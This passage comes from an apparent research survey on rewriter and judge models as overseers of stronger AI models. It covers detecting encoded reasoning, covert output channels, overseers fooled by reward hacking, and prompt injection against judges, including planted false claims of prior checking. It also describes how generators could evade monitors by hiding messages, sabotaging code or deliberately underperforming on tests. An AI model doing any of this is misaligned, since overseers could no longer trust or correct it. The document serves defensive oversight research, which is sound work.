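Suppose both models answer 40% of a set of questions correctly on their own. With the text, the receiver gets 90% right and the sentinel 60%. The text therefore raises the receiver's accuracy by 50 percentage points and the sentinel's by 20, a gap of 30 points. The normalised gap is 0.6, because the sentinel misses 30 of the 50 points that the receiver gains. In the experiments, both models had to answer immediately, since a model that could reason first might not need the text.

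This method doesn't need a paraphraser that removes the code or a sample of reasoning known to contain no hidden code. It can also detect codes carried by the text's meaning, if they help with the question the tester chose.

### The coin-flip experiment

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models whose codes they knew. They used reinforcement learning to train three models to follow a coin through a series of flips and report which side ended up on top. One model reasoned in plain language, one learned one codeword for each side of the coin, and one learned two codewords for each side.

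When the four-codeword model read its own reasoning, its accuracy rose by 52 percentage points. The plain-language model gained only about 4 from the same text, which gives a normalised gap of 0.92. The two-codeword model gained 37 points, for a gap of 0.29. When a model read text by an identical copy of itself, the gap was close to zero, as expected.

The gap depends on more than the number of unfamiliar words. The two-codeword model was missing two of the four codewords in the text above. The plain-language model was also missing two codewords when it read the two-codeword model's reasoning, but there the gap was 0.70. Perhaps a model that has learned half a code can work out the rest from context. A defender therefore has to measure a model's understanding and can't infer it from the model's vocabulary.

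### More thinking time and related readers

Extra thinking time helped the sentinel. Anwar and colleagues gave untrained Qwen models of 3 and 14 billion parameters reasoning that contained two codewords, and made them think longer before answering. As the thinking time increased, the gap shrank and the models more often stated what the codewords meant. A rewriter might benefit too, although its users would have to wait. But the code was very simple, with each word standing for one side of a coin, and extra time might not help as much with a harder one.

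Another experiment suggests that a model's code is easier for related models to read. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on between 2,000 and 6,000 examples of reasoning in a cipher. They measured how well different models, called sentinels, could extract a secret from the trained model's reasoning when the secret did not appear in plain text. The gap grew with more training for every sentinel, but it was smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on GPT-5, even though GPT-5 is newer.

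Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the same family can partly decode such text, perhaps because they share tendencies from their training. Stricter safeguards in GPT-5 could also explain the result, since a model that refuses to extract a secret scores the same as one that can't.

If the first explanation is right, a rewriter related to the generator may detect a code that an unrelated one would miss, but it may also unintentionally carry the code over into its paraphrase, as may have happened in Shportko's experiment.

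### What the gap can miss

The gap depends on the question the tester asks. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues disguised the words in a chain of thought with a cipher that left the numbers readable. When they asked the models for the answer to a mathematics problem, the gap stayed near zero, because the numbers were enough to find it. They also added remarks about being in a test to some of the texts, and asked the models whether a text contained one. The gap on this question rose sharply as the cipher covered more words.

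Tests that only measure accuracy on mathematics could also miss hidden reasoning. A model might do its algebra openly and use a code for something else, and its score would not change.

A model can also use a code without producing a gap. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write loan summaries with a more positive tone for Welsh applicants and a more negative one for English applicants. An untrained copy could predict the decisions from the summaries as well as the trained model could, with about 88% accuracy, because any reader can recognize a negative tone. The researchers do not count this as steganography, but a rewriter that preserves tone would still pass the signal on.

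The gap also depends on the sentinel's ability. A weak sentinel may miss things that nobody has hidden, which makes the gap too large. It may also benefit more from ordinary reasoning than the receiver does because it needs more help, which makes the gap too small. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as sentinel, the gap was negative when the cipher covered only a small part of the text. Anwar and colleagues recommend using several sentinels of different ability.

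An operator could still learn something by using the rewriter itself as the sentinel. A large gap would not show whether the generator was using a code or the rewriter was simply out of its depth, but in either case the rewriter would be editing text that it only partly understood. (Anwar and colleagues have also trained a paraphraser to reduce the gap.)

An adversarial generator could also defeat the measurement. It could deliberately do badly when tested as the receiver, which would make its own text look useless to it, or it could hide information that becomes useful only after the test.

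### Codes that nobody taught

Researchers planted the codes in all of these successful demonstrations. Anwar and colleagues had to simulate encoded reasoning because they considered current models' ability to do it rudimentary. According to earlier work they cite, models can reason in simple codes when told to, but do worse as the task gets more complex. Codes can also arise without anyone designing them when training penalises certain words, but these codes are still a response to pressure from the developer.

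The evidence about codes that arise in ordinary training comes mainly from three Claude models that Anthropic tested, none of which showed signs of one. As of April 2026, Anwar and colleagues knew of no other leading developer that had publicly reported such a test. The results are fairly reassuring about codes in wording that substantially help with mathematics, because they were the same across three models and two paraphrasers. They are much weaker evidence about codes in meaning or reasoning on other subjects. The strange passages from o3 and the denser reasoning of Mythos 5 don't settle whether models develop such codes, because nobody has shown that the wording carries hidden reasoning.

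There is therefore no public evidence that ordinary training produces encoded reasoning, and only limited evidence that it does not. The evidence that models leave some of their reasoning unwritten is much stronger. Anthropic cautions in the Mythos Preview system card that even if the model doesn't encode its reasoning, it may not always write down what a monitor would need to know.

### Reasoning that leaves no text

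A language model performs a limited amount of computation for each word fragment it writes. Writing out intermediate steps lets it build on earlier results, which is why a chain of thought helps with long problems. But the model can solve some problems without writing out intermediate steps, which leaves no written reasoning for a rewriter to read or paraphrase.

A model could in principle also use the extra computation from writing more text, whatever its content. Lanham and colleagues tested this by replacing the chain of thought with dots, up to the length of the longest chain the model wrote for that question. Accuracy did not improve on any of the eight tasks and fell slightly on some. Roger's models that counted to 3,000 also did poorly. These models had little or no training in using meaningless text to think, so the results show only that they didn't do so by default.

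Other results from 2023 show how often a model can reach the same answer without written reasoning. On three sets of science questions, adding the chain of thought changed the model's final answer less than 10% of the time. On the easiest set, the model got 96% right with or without it. But on AQuA, the chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time.

Larger models depended less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion. Lanham and colleagues found the same pattern in addition problems, where they could control the difficulty. Written working changed the result less often for easier sums and for larger models. Models have improved a lot since then, and if the pattern still holds, many problems that once required written steps no longer do.

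*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected. This finding comes from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models.

A model may also have some control over what it writes down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

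If the model reaches an answer without writing down its reasoning, a rewriter can still correct the answer, but it has only the answer to judge. If the model settles on an answer before writing a chain of thought, a paraphraser can change every sentence of that chain without changing the answer.

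## Outputs the rewriter never sees or cannot judge

Harm can get past a rewriter without any hidden code. Some of a model's output never goes through the rewriter, and some goes through unchanged because the rewriter doesn't detect the problem or can't write anything better.

### Complete mediation

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for secure design, including complete mediation, the rule that every access must be checked. Saltzer and Schroeder applied this rule to startup, recovery from failure, shutdown and maintenance as well as to normal operation. They were also wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since a user's permissions may have changed.

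Every output has to pass through the rewriter. If the rewriter crashes or takes too long, the service has to withhold the answer rather than send the draft. If the generator edits a report after the rewriter has finished with it, the report has to go through again.

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended refusing access by default. A mistake in such a system usually blocks something legitimate, and somebody complains. A system that allows everything except a list of forbidden cases is more dangerous, because a mistake lets something through and may go unnoticed for years. *Access Control and Authorization*, a university course page, warns that such a list "fails open the moment you forget an entry." A new kind of output from an assistant, such as a calendar invitation, should therefore stay switched off until someone has decided how to check it.

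### The confinement problem

To apply the rule, an operator has to know every way information can leave the system. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, tried to list them for a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. A tax program has to read the customer's income, but it could also pass the figure to the program's owner. The confinement problem is how to let the program do its work while preventing it from leaking the data. Leaks are harder to detect than calculation errors because they usually leave no sign, while an error leaves the customer with a wrong answer as evidence.

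Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious. The program could remember the data until its owner next uses it, save the data in a file or send a message to another program. Others are less so. The owner receives a copy of the bill, so the amount could carry information. The program could also vary how hard it works the computer, and another program could detect the slowdowns. Lampson sorted these routes into three kinds:

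- storage, such as files, which one program writes and another reads later
- legitimate channels, such as the bill, which have a proper purpose but can carry something extra
- covert channels, such as the load on the computer, which nobody intended to carry information at all

Cutting the program off from everything would solve the problem but make most programs useless. Lampson's more practical rule is that any untrusted program called by a confined one must also be confined. Many of today's agents hand part of a task to another model, and under this rule the second model's outputs need the same checks as the first's. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

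### What an assistant produces besides prose

The table is a starting inventory for a system whose rewriter edits only the final reply.

| Output | Who or what receives it | What the rewriter does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Prose in the reply | The user | Rewrites it |
| Code in the reply | The user, who may run it | Reads it, but may have to copy it exactly |
| Tool calls | Other programs, websites, other people | Nothing |
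| Files | The user, colleagues, other programs | Nothing |
| Stored memory | The same model in later conversations | Nothing |
| Length of the draft | Anyone who sees the reply or a bill based on the draft | Changes the reply's length, but not the bill |
| Timing of the reply | Anyone waiting for it | Adds its own delay to the generator's |

Tool calls are the most serious omission because they take effect before there is a reply to rewrite. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 had made all its tool calls before the rewriter read the draft. If one of them had sent an email to the wrong person, rewriting the reply could not have undone it.

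An operator can put a check in front of every tool call, but a rewriter is poorly suited to the job because rewording a command to delete a folder doesn't make it harmless. The check has to let the command through, block it or change what it does, and a monitor or a set of fixed rules is usually better for that.

Files and memory are easier to cover, since the operator can send their contents through the rewriter before saving them. But the rewriter may introduce a wrong figure into a spreadsheet, and a small error in a stored memory can affect every later conversation. If memory is left unchecked, a generator could pass itself notes that the user never reads. Lampson required a confined program to have no memory from one use to the next, which few people would now accept in an assistant.

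Length and timing carry much less information. If a service charges by the length of the draft, and that length can take any of 1,024 values, the bill can carry at most 10 bits. Rounding the length to one of four values lowers the limit to 2 bits, and charging a fixed price per answer removes the channel. Lampson called this masking, which means the caller decides in advance what the channel will show. For timing, the service could release every reply after the same delay, but then every user waits as long as the slowest answer takes. Where masking is too wasteful, Lampson's alternative is to limit the channel's capacity and accept a small leak.

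These last two channels matter only if the generator is sending signals and someone is receiving them. A tool call or a file can do damage even if the generator has only made a mistake, so those are the gaps to close first.

### Two limits of a weak rewriter

Text that reaches the rewriter may still come out unchanged or worse. Roger and Greenblatt identified two limits that result from using a rewriter weaker than the generator.

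The first is that the rewriter may understand a passage perfectly and still be unable to write an equally good alternative. Their example is a large prime number in a piece of cryptography. The rewriter might suspect that the generator chose the prime to carry a message, but have no way of finding another one.

A single number of this kind can carry a lot of information. There are roughly 2¹⁰¹³ primes that are exactly 1,024 bits long, so a free choice among them can carry about 1,013 bits. Paraphrased text would need almost 340 kilobytes to carry the same message, at the 3 bits per kilobyte that Roger and Greenblatt measured.

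Giving the rewriter ordinary software that generates large primes quickly would help. But the rewriter would also have to change everything else that depends on the number, possibly including data already stored. For many other constants, no such software exists. If a draft recommends a safety margin of 1.7 for a bridge component, a rewriter that doesn't know the engineering can only copy the 1.7 or guess a replacement.

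The second limit is that the rewriter may not understand an output well enough to know what it can safely change. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of a program that calls two functions (named pieces of code that each do one job) in a row. The order of the calls might carry a hidden bit, or the program might need that order to work, and telling which can require deep knowledge of the whole program.

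Suppose one function applies a discount to a price of $100 and the next adds 20% tax. If the discount is 10%, the total is $108 in either order. If the discount is a fixed $10, the total is $108 when the discount comes first and $110 when the tax comes first. A rewriter given only the two calls can't determine whether swapping them is safe, because the rule for the discount may be in another file. It also can't determine whether the original order was right.

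Both problems apply to harmful content as well as hidden messages. If a rewriter doesn't understand a program, the safe choice is usually to leave it unchanged, which also preserves any mistake or sabotage in it.

As a partial remedy, Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising the generator for text that is hard to paraphrase or understand. The generator would have to use standard textbook examples, take its primes from a common cryptographic library and follow coding rules that leave few optional choices. This should work well for routine tasks, but it is less useful when the best answer is unusual, and people often want a strong model for such answers. Roger and Greenblatt also warn that the loss of quality might become too great if the best available model were far more capable than the best model that could be trusted as a paraphraser.

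### How oversight changes as the gap grows

No study in this area directly measures the capability gap between a model and its rewriter. Most of the evidence concerns weaker models or people judging the work of stronger models. Judging is easier than rewriting because it only requires a verdict.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to provide it. They rated the models with Elo scores, the system that chess players use. If the overseer's rating in a game is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

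p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. Each rating applies to one game and one role. Engels and colleagues then fitted lines to show how these ratings rise with a model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

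From these lines, they estimated the chance of successful oversight when the opponent was 400 points ahead in general ability:

- 51.7% in a debate, where the overseer has to decide which of two models is right
- 13.5% in Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden killer
- 10.0% in a game about finding deliberate flaws in computer programs
- 9.4% in a role-played attempt by an AI to escape from a company

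The estimates already assume the overseer gets some help from intermediate stages, in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. The estimates generally fall further as the gap widens. The debate figure is much higher than the others, but a judge guessing at random would get 50%.

The program game is the closest to a rewriter's work, and its results are more encouraging than the estimate of 10.0%. In the games actually played, even the strongest attackers did not clearly win more than half the time against the weakest overseers. Stronger attackers won more often only because more of their sabotaged programs worked, and those that worked were no harder to detect than weaker attackers' working programs. However, the programs were short and the flaws simple, and Engels and colleagues say that people would often have found the flaws obvious.

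In the other three games, extra general ability helped the overseer more than it helped its opponent. This is a reason to use the most capable rewriter one can still trust, since it may do better against the generator even if both improve by the same amount.

### Convincing answers that are wrong

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied training that rewards a model for answers people are likely to approve. They compared two small models before and after this training, one that answered questions about long stories and one that wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

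Evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. The share of wrong answers about stories that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward and from 47% to 70% with another. The share of faulty programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%. The trained model's programs were harder to read and had fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed.

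The story experiment has serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it had cut the stories so short during training that 86% to 88% of the questions were probably unanswerable. The model that assigned the rewards was never given the stories. When they supplied the full text and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They re-ran only one of the two story setups, and did not repeat the tests with human judges or retrain the programming model. They also found that the code had cut short about a third of the programming problems.

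The reported effects are therefore probably too large, and they are weak evidence about a well-run training process. But they are relevant to a rewriter that receives only the draft. Like the reward model in the flawed experiment, it has no story to check the answer against and can only judge whether the argument sounds right.

In a more recent experiment, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues gave the judge the whole problem (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using verdicts from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the reward. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook it. Its accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell, while the judge kept approving more of its answers. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching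 off its reasoning and limiting it to fifty words, the model's accuracy began to fall sooner.

### Is it the gap or the judge?

These results suggest that oversight fails because the judge is weaker than the model it judges. Wang (2026) tested this idea in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* by training two small Qwen models on school mathematics with a range of judges, nearly all at least as large as the model being trained.

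If the gap were what mattered, a judge with a bigger advantage should hold out for longer. In one comparison that Wang had planned in advance, the opposite happened. A judge with 3 billion parameters was about six times the size of its generator, and a judge with 7 billion was about five times the size of a larger generator. The smaller judge had the bigger advantage, both in size and in initial skill, but it was fooled after about 26 training steps, compared with 90 for the larger one. (Wang counted a judge as fooled once it accepted half of the share of wrong answers it had rejected at the start.)

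By late in training, the 7B judge accepted about half of all wrong answers, and every other judge accepted at least three quarters. One answer the 7B judge accepted was to a problem about three children who drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The working was clear and correct until the last line, which gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Across the twelve pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less by the end. Wang notes that twelve pairings are too few to separate the effect of the judge's own ability from that of the gap between judge and generator, and only one pairing had a judge smaller than the generator. Both effects probably matter. A rewriter as large as its generator can still pass a fluent answer that contains a simple mistake.

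A judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the text. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) found that judges were up to 40 percentage points less accurate on one set of test cases written by Claude than on a set from another model, even though the errors were equally subtle. Results for the rewriter that Jiang and colleagues tested also varied with the upstream model.

### When checking is easier than producing

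The usual reply is that a checker doesn't need to be as good as the author. Someone who can't solve a hard sudoku can still confirm that a finished one is right. Roger and Greenblatt argued similarly that paraphrasing is often easier than writing an answer from scratch, and their results on mathematics questions supported this.

The argument works best when the task provides a way to test the answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked weaker models to judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and to ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. In one pairing, Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5% of the puzzles, while the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5%. The judge scored 14 points higher when a critic debated the stronger model than when the stronger model only defended its own answer. A critic can point to a worked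 example that the proposed rule gets wrong, or to an input that makes a program fail, and the judge can check that without solving the whole problem.

The critic helped in three of the five pairings and made no difference in the other two. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critique instead of checking it.

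Argument alone is less dependable. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides of questions about little-known technology. Reading the debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance. Most of the other AI judges showed no comparable gain.

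Checking is also hard when the evidence is scattered through a long piece of work. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), the best AI judge caught 54.5% of the faults in research agents' use of tools and 47.5% of those in their final reports. Several leading models were better at spotting a badly formed tool call than a claim that the evidence didn't support. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested six judges on agents' tool calls. On hard cases without a reference answer, all six scored between 77% and 82% for four of the five generators, so the choice of judge made little difference there and the limit seems to come from the task.

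Older models can still usefully judge newer ones when they have answers to compare. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used models from the previous half-year to predict how well newer ones would perform. Comparing answers in pairs worked much better than scoring each one alone, and it mattered less which of the strongest older models did the judging. A rewriter normally sees only one draft, so it has nothing to compare. Comparison also offers little protection against a generator that adapts, since Kenton and colleagues found that their model learned to exploit a judge of pairs even faster than a judge of single answers.

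Checking an output sometimes takes the same work as producing it. Kenton and colleagues point out that a judge who finds a mistake in a mathematical argument still doesn't know whether the final answer is wrong, because a flawed argument can reach the right answer by luck. To find out, the judge may have to solve the problem independently. Aligner's flat truthfulness scores with GPT-4 suggest a similar difficulty with facts. A rewriter can't recognise a wrong dose if it has never learned the right one and can't look it up.

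The evidence therefore supports the reply for programs with thorough tests, puzzles with worked examples, and mathematics where each step is easy to follow. It supports the reply much less for research reports, specialist facts, and code whose tests cover only the simple cases.

Even on the favourable tasks, a rewriter has to correct wrong answers as well as detect them. A single failed test proves that a program is wrong but doesn't supply the correct one. Gemini 3 Flash could use a good objection to reject a wrong answer to a puzzle, but with a solve rate of 12.5%, it would rarely have been able to replace it with the right one.

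## Text that acts as an instruction to the rewriter

A draft can also change the task the rewriter performs. The most direct way is prompt injection, in which the rewriter follows an instruction in the text it is supposed to edit.

Google Translate, like a rewriter, is meant to turn one text into another. *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (Android Authority, 2026) reports that the app's Advanced mode sometimes followed instructions in the text people entered and replied instead of translating. Switching to the older Classic mode avoided this. Commenters on the forum post *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model* disagreed about which language setting triggered the problem, and some could not reproduce it.

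### One stream of text

A correction prompt is usually a template with slots. In a template that Campbell and colleagues gave ordinary models to classify harm, the instructions and a list of harms come first, then the user's message, then the assistant's answer. A correction prompt can follow the same order, with software pasting the draft into the last slot. The rewriter reads the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens and continues from the end. The draft is then the last thing it reads before writing, and only a short label separates the draft from the operator's instructions.

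Database software avoids a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, so that a customer's name can't run as a command. Language models have no such separation, but their developers put markers around each part of the text to show whether it came from the operator, the user, the model itself or a tool, and train models to give some of these sources more authority than others.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well models keep track of these markers. They put identical passages of web text inside different markers and trained simple classifiers to identify the marker from the model's internal activations, so the classifiers could learn only the markers' effect. They then marked text that sounded like a user's as tool output. Across four models, the classifiers gave it a 76% to 88% probability of being user text and a less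 than 20% probability of being tool output. The models were evidently judging who was speaking mainly by how the text sounded.

A draft sounds like an assistant's answer because an assistant wrote it, so a rewriter might treat parts of it as its own earlier writing, which models normally rely on and continue. Ye and colleagues did not test rewriters, so this is only a plausible extension of their result.

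A corrector trained specifically for the task, such as Aligner, depends less on written instructions, which may make it harder to divert. But the models that wrote its training drafts had no reason to address a corrector, so it had little opportunity to learn how to handle drafts that do.

### Commands, false context and persuasion

A draft can contain a direct command to the rewriter, such as to leave a passage alone. Commands are the easiest kind of steering to spot, since there is no legitimate reason for a draft to contain orders for its rewriter. But many good drafts contain commands for the user, such as the steps of a recipe, so a filter can't delete every sentence that reads like an instruction.

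False context misinforms the rewriter about its situation without telling it what to do. For example, a note might falsely say that someone has already checked a passage. If the note were true, leaving the passage alone might be the right decision, and the rewriter often can't verify it.

Ordinary persuasion is about the subject of the answer and is not addressed to the rewriter. For example, a confident tone or an appeal to expertise can make a weak claim look strong. Because the persuasion is part of the answer, a filter has no separate passage to remove.

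A defence that stops commands may not stop the other two. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, 2026) describes an earlier test in which the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 caught direct commands in professional documents but detected none of the passages that presented a false conclusion in the document's own vocabulary.

### How easily text steers a model judge

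Most of the relevant measurements concern judge models, which, like rewriters, read another model's text under instructions, but return a grade instead of a new version. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) tested a simple grading prompt with no protection. Adding an instruction to the essays raised marks by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and one gained 16.

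Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, tested seven newer models as judges. Other models searched for a single fixed text that would earn a good result on any question, and the researchers then tried the best texts on 60 new questions. On school mathematics, the text contained no solution, and the judge had the correct answer for comparison. When everything was in one message, the judges still passed the text between 28% (GPT-5.4) and 89% (Qwen3-8B) of the time. The successful texts usually combined the desired verdict with a false claim of either prior checking or authority.

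The planted text worked far less often when the judge had to choose between two answers, winning at most 10% of the time under the same layout. The attacker didn't know which position its text would occupy, which made a fixed text less effective. A rewriter reads only one draft, so it lacks this protection.

Persuasion also works on judges. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added seven kinds of persuasive language to flawed solutions without changing their content. All the judges it examined were vulnerable, and combining several kinds had a larger effect. Persuasion could still reverse a correct ranking when the judge was asked to compare two solutions.

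Judges may also favour text from models like themselves. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether planted instructions had taken over an agent, and found it 2.4 percentage points more lenient towards its own model family. That bias is small compared with the judge's other errors. In a sample checked by people, it missed 24 of the 60 agents that had followed the planted instructions. A majority vote of three judges from different companies caught about 95%. For a rewriter, a preference for familiar text may matter less than a failure to detect manipulation.

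Choosing a smaller or larger rewriter does not reliably help. Nguyen and colleagues tested 19 models acting as agents and found that, on average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded. The larger Llama and Gemma models resisted better than the smaller ones, but Qwen2.5-32B did worse than Qwen2.5-14B. GPT-5 followed planted instructions in 26.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated the planted instructions as necessary steps in the user's task and completed both, so being good at following instructions can make a model more vulnerable.

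### Marking the draft and warning the rewriter

The simplest defence is to put clear markers around the untrusted text and tell the model that nothing inside them is an instruction. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with five models on tasks chosen because attacks on them often succeeded. Without a defence, 58.2% of the attacks succeeded. Markers and a short reminder reduced this to 25.7%. A stronger version, which told the model to follow only the original request and repeated the warning after every new piece of text, reduced it to 14.3%.

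The effect on ordinary work varied widely. With the stronger version, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed more of its tasks, probably because it was no longer distracted, while Gemma-3-12B's completion rate fell by 16.9 percentage points.

Markers are less dependable against passages that give false context. In Pai's tests, they cut the success rate of such passages from 14.4% to 6.7% with Claude Haiku 4.5, but made no real difference with Llama 3.1 8B. A marker shows the model where a passage came from but doesn't help it decide whether the passage's claims are true.

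### Ranking instructions by source

Developers also train models to put the operator's instructions above the user's and to give a tool's output no authority. An operator might therefore present the draft as a tool's output, so that the rewriter would give any instructions in it the least weight.

Gros and Gleave expected this to work and tested it on their judges. The table shows how often the planted text earned a pass on school mathematics. In the two "tool output" columns, the judge received the text to be judged as the result of a made-up tool call. In the other two, it received that text in the user's message and its instructions in the operator's message.

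| Judge | User's message | User's message, with warning | Tool output | Tool output, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 2% | 60% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75% | 65% | 97% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 36% | 91% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 52% | 91% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26% | 34% | 53% | 15% |

Putting the text in tool output, supposedly the least trusted place, often made attacks more successful. Gros and Gleave compared tool output with another layout 60 times across three tasks. Attacks succeeded clearly more often with tool output in 29 of those comparisons and clearly less often in one.

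Their explanation is that tools are usually accurate. A model learns in training that a search result or a calculation is better evidence than its own memory, so it may accept a false statement more readily when it seems to come from a tool. The hierarchy ranks sources by their authority to give instructions, but a model also has to judge which sources are reliable, and it may confuse authority with reliability. That would make false context especially effective in a tool's output.

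The results come from models at their default settings, and most of these models did not reason at length before answering. When Gros and Gleave replayed the attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with a moderate amount of reasoning, the success rate for tool output fell from 97% to 27%. They did not search for new attacks on the reasoning version, so 27% may underestimate how often it can be attacked successfully.

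An operator also can't assume the warning will help. It almost completely protected GPT-5.4 in one layout and did nothing in the other. Operators should therefore test the exact prompt with the exact rewriter, because neither the hierarchy nor results from another model predict how that rewriter will behave.

### Training a model to keep instructions and data apart

Markers rely on the model to distinguish instructions from data, which it may never have learned to do. StruQ and SecAlign are training methods that teach this distinction. StruQ trains a model on prompts with separate fields for instructions and data, so that it learns to follow only the instructions in the instruction field. SecAlign uses pairs of answers to train a model to prefer the one that follows the intended instruction over the one that follows a planted instruction.

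A rewriter seems well suited to this kind of training. Its owner can often change its parameters, and it performs one task with one fixed prompt. It also never needs to follow instructions in its input, whereas an agent may have to carry out a list of jobs it finds in a file.

The results depend strongly on the test. Nguyen and colleagues compared two Meta-SecAlign models with the Llama models they were made from. Attack success fell from 25.8% to 11.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Meta-SecAlign was the only one of three additional defences that clearly helped.

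In *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) report weaker results for SecAlign. Earlier tests had mostly checked whether the planted task appeared at the start of an answer, but some models did the user's task first and the planted one afterwards. When Datta and colleagues counted a success anywhere in the answer, the simplest attack worked 38% of the time. On a set of coding tasks unlike the training data, the attack success rate was 82% with SecAlign and 83% for an undefended model.

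A long rewrite could begin with careful corrections and go wrong halfway through, so a test that covers only the opening would miss the failure.

### Cleaning the text first

Another approach is to remove the planted text before it reaches the main model. In May 2026, Datta and colleagues compared their method, SONAR, with nine others, including several that don't clean the text. They measured how often attacks succeeded and used another model to score how well the final answer did what the user had asked.

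The table averages their results over four kinds of attack on AlpacaFarm, a set of general requests, and over four kinds of task on BIPIA, which includes email and code. Lower scores are better for attacks, and higher scores are better for tasks. The AlpacaFarm figures are for Llama 3 8B and models trained from it.

| Method | What it does | AlpacaFarm attacks | AlpacaFarm tasks | BIPIA attacks | BIPIA tasks |
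|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 76% | 50% | 44% | 40% |
| Instruction defence | Warns the model | 55% | 30% | 35% | 49% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the task after the data | 70% | 25% | 38% | 55% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | 19% | 40% | 27% | 32% |
| SecAlign | Trains the model | 22% | 71% | 43% | 53% |
| DataSentinel | Blocks suspicious input | 7% | 3% | 24% | 44% |
| PromptArmor | Has a model remove planted text | 27% | 47% | 41% | 52% |
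| DataFilter | Has a trained filter remove planted text | 7% | 63% | 23% | 55% |
| PromptLocate | Finds and removes planted text | 5% | 86% | 32% | 54% |
| Paraphrase | Rewrites everything | 35% | 47% | 24% | 66% |
| SONAR | Removes out-of-place sentences | 0.4% | 87% | 5% | 61% |

Attack success rates alone can be misleading. DataSentinel let few attacks through on AlpacaFarm, but only because it blocked nearly everything, which left almost none of the user's task done. Methods also performed very differently on the two benchmarks. PromptLocate did very well on AlpacaFarm but let nearly a third of attacks through on BIPIA, which Datta and colleagues attribute to its training data.

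SONAR works differently from the other cleaners because it doesn't use a model that writes text. It uses a small model that reads two sentences and estimates whether one supports or contradicts the other. For each sentence i in the untrusted text, SONAR calculates c, the probability that the sentence contradicts the user's instruction, and a, the extent to which the instruction supports the sentence. It combines them into a suspicion score

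q(i) = Z(c(i)) + Z(−a(i))

where Z is the number of standard deviations by which a value differs from the average for that text. It flags any sentence whose score is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average score, along with sentences that read like commands. It then removes the flagged sentences and any suspicious neighbours connected to them.

Suppose nine sentences in a ten-sentence text share the same pair of values, and the tenth is much more suspicious on both measures. The tenth scores 3 on each measure, for a total of 6. The threshold works out to 3, so SONAR flags the tenth sentence.

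If no sentence stands out, SONAR removes the most suspicious one anyway. This lowered task performance on clean text by an average of 4.3 percentage points. That may be acceptable for a web page with plenty of spare detail, but a user would probably object if every good answer lost a sentence.

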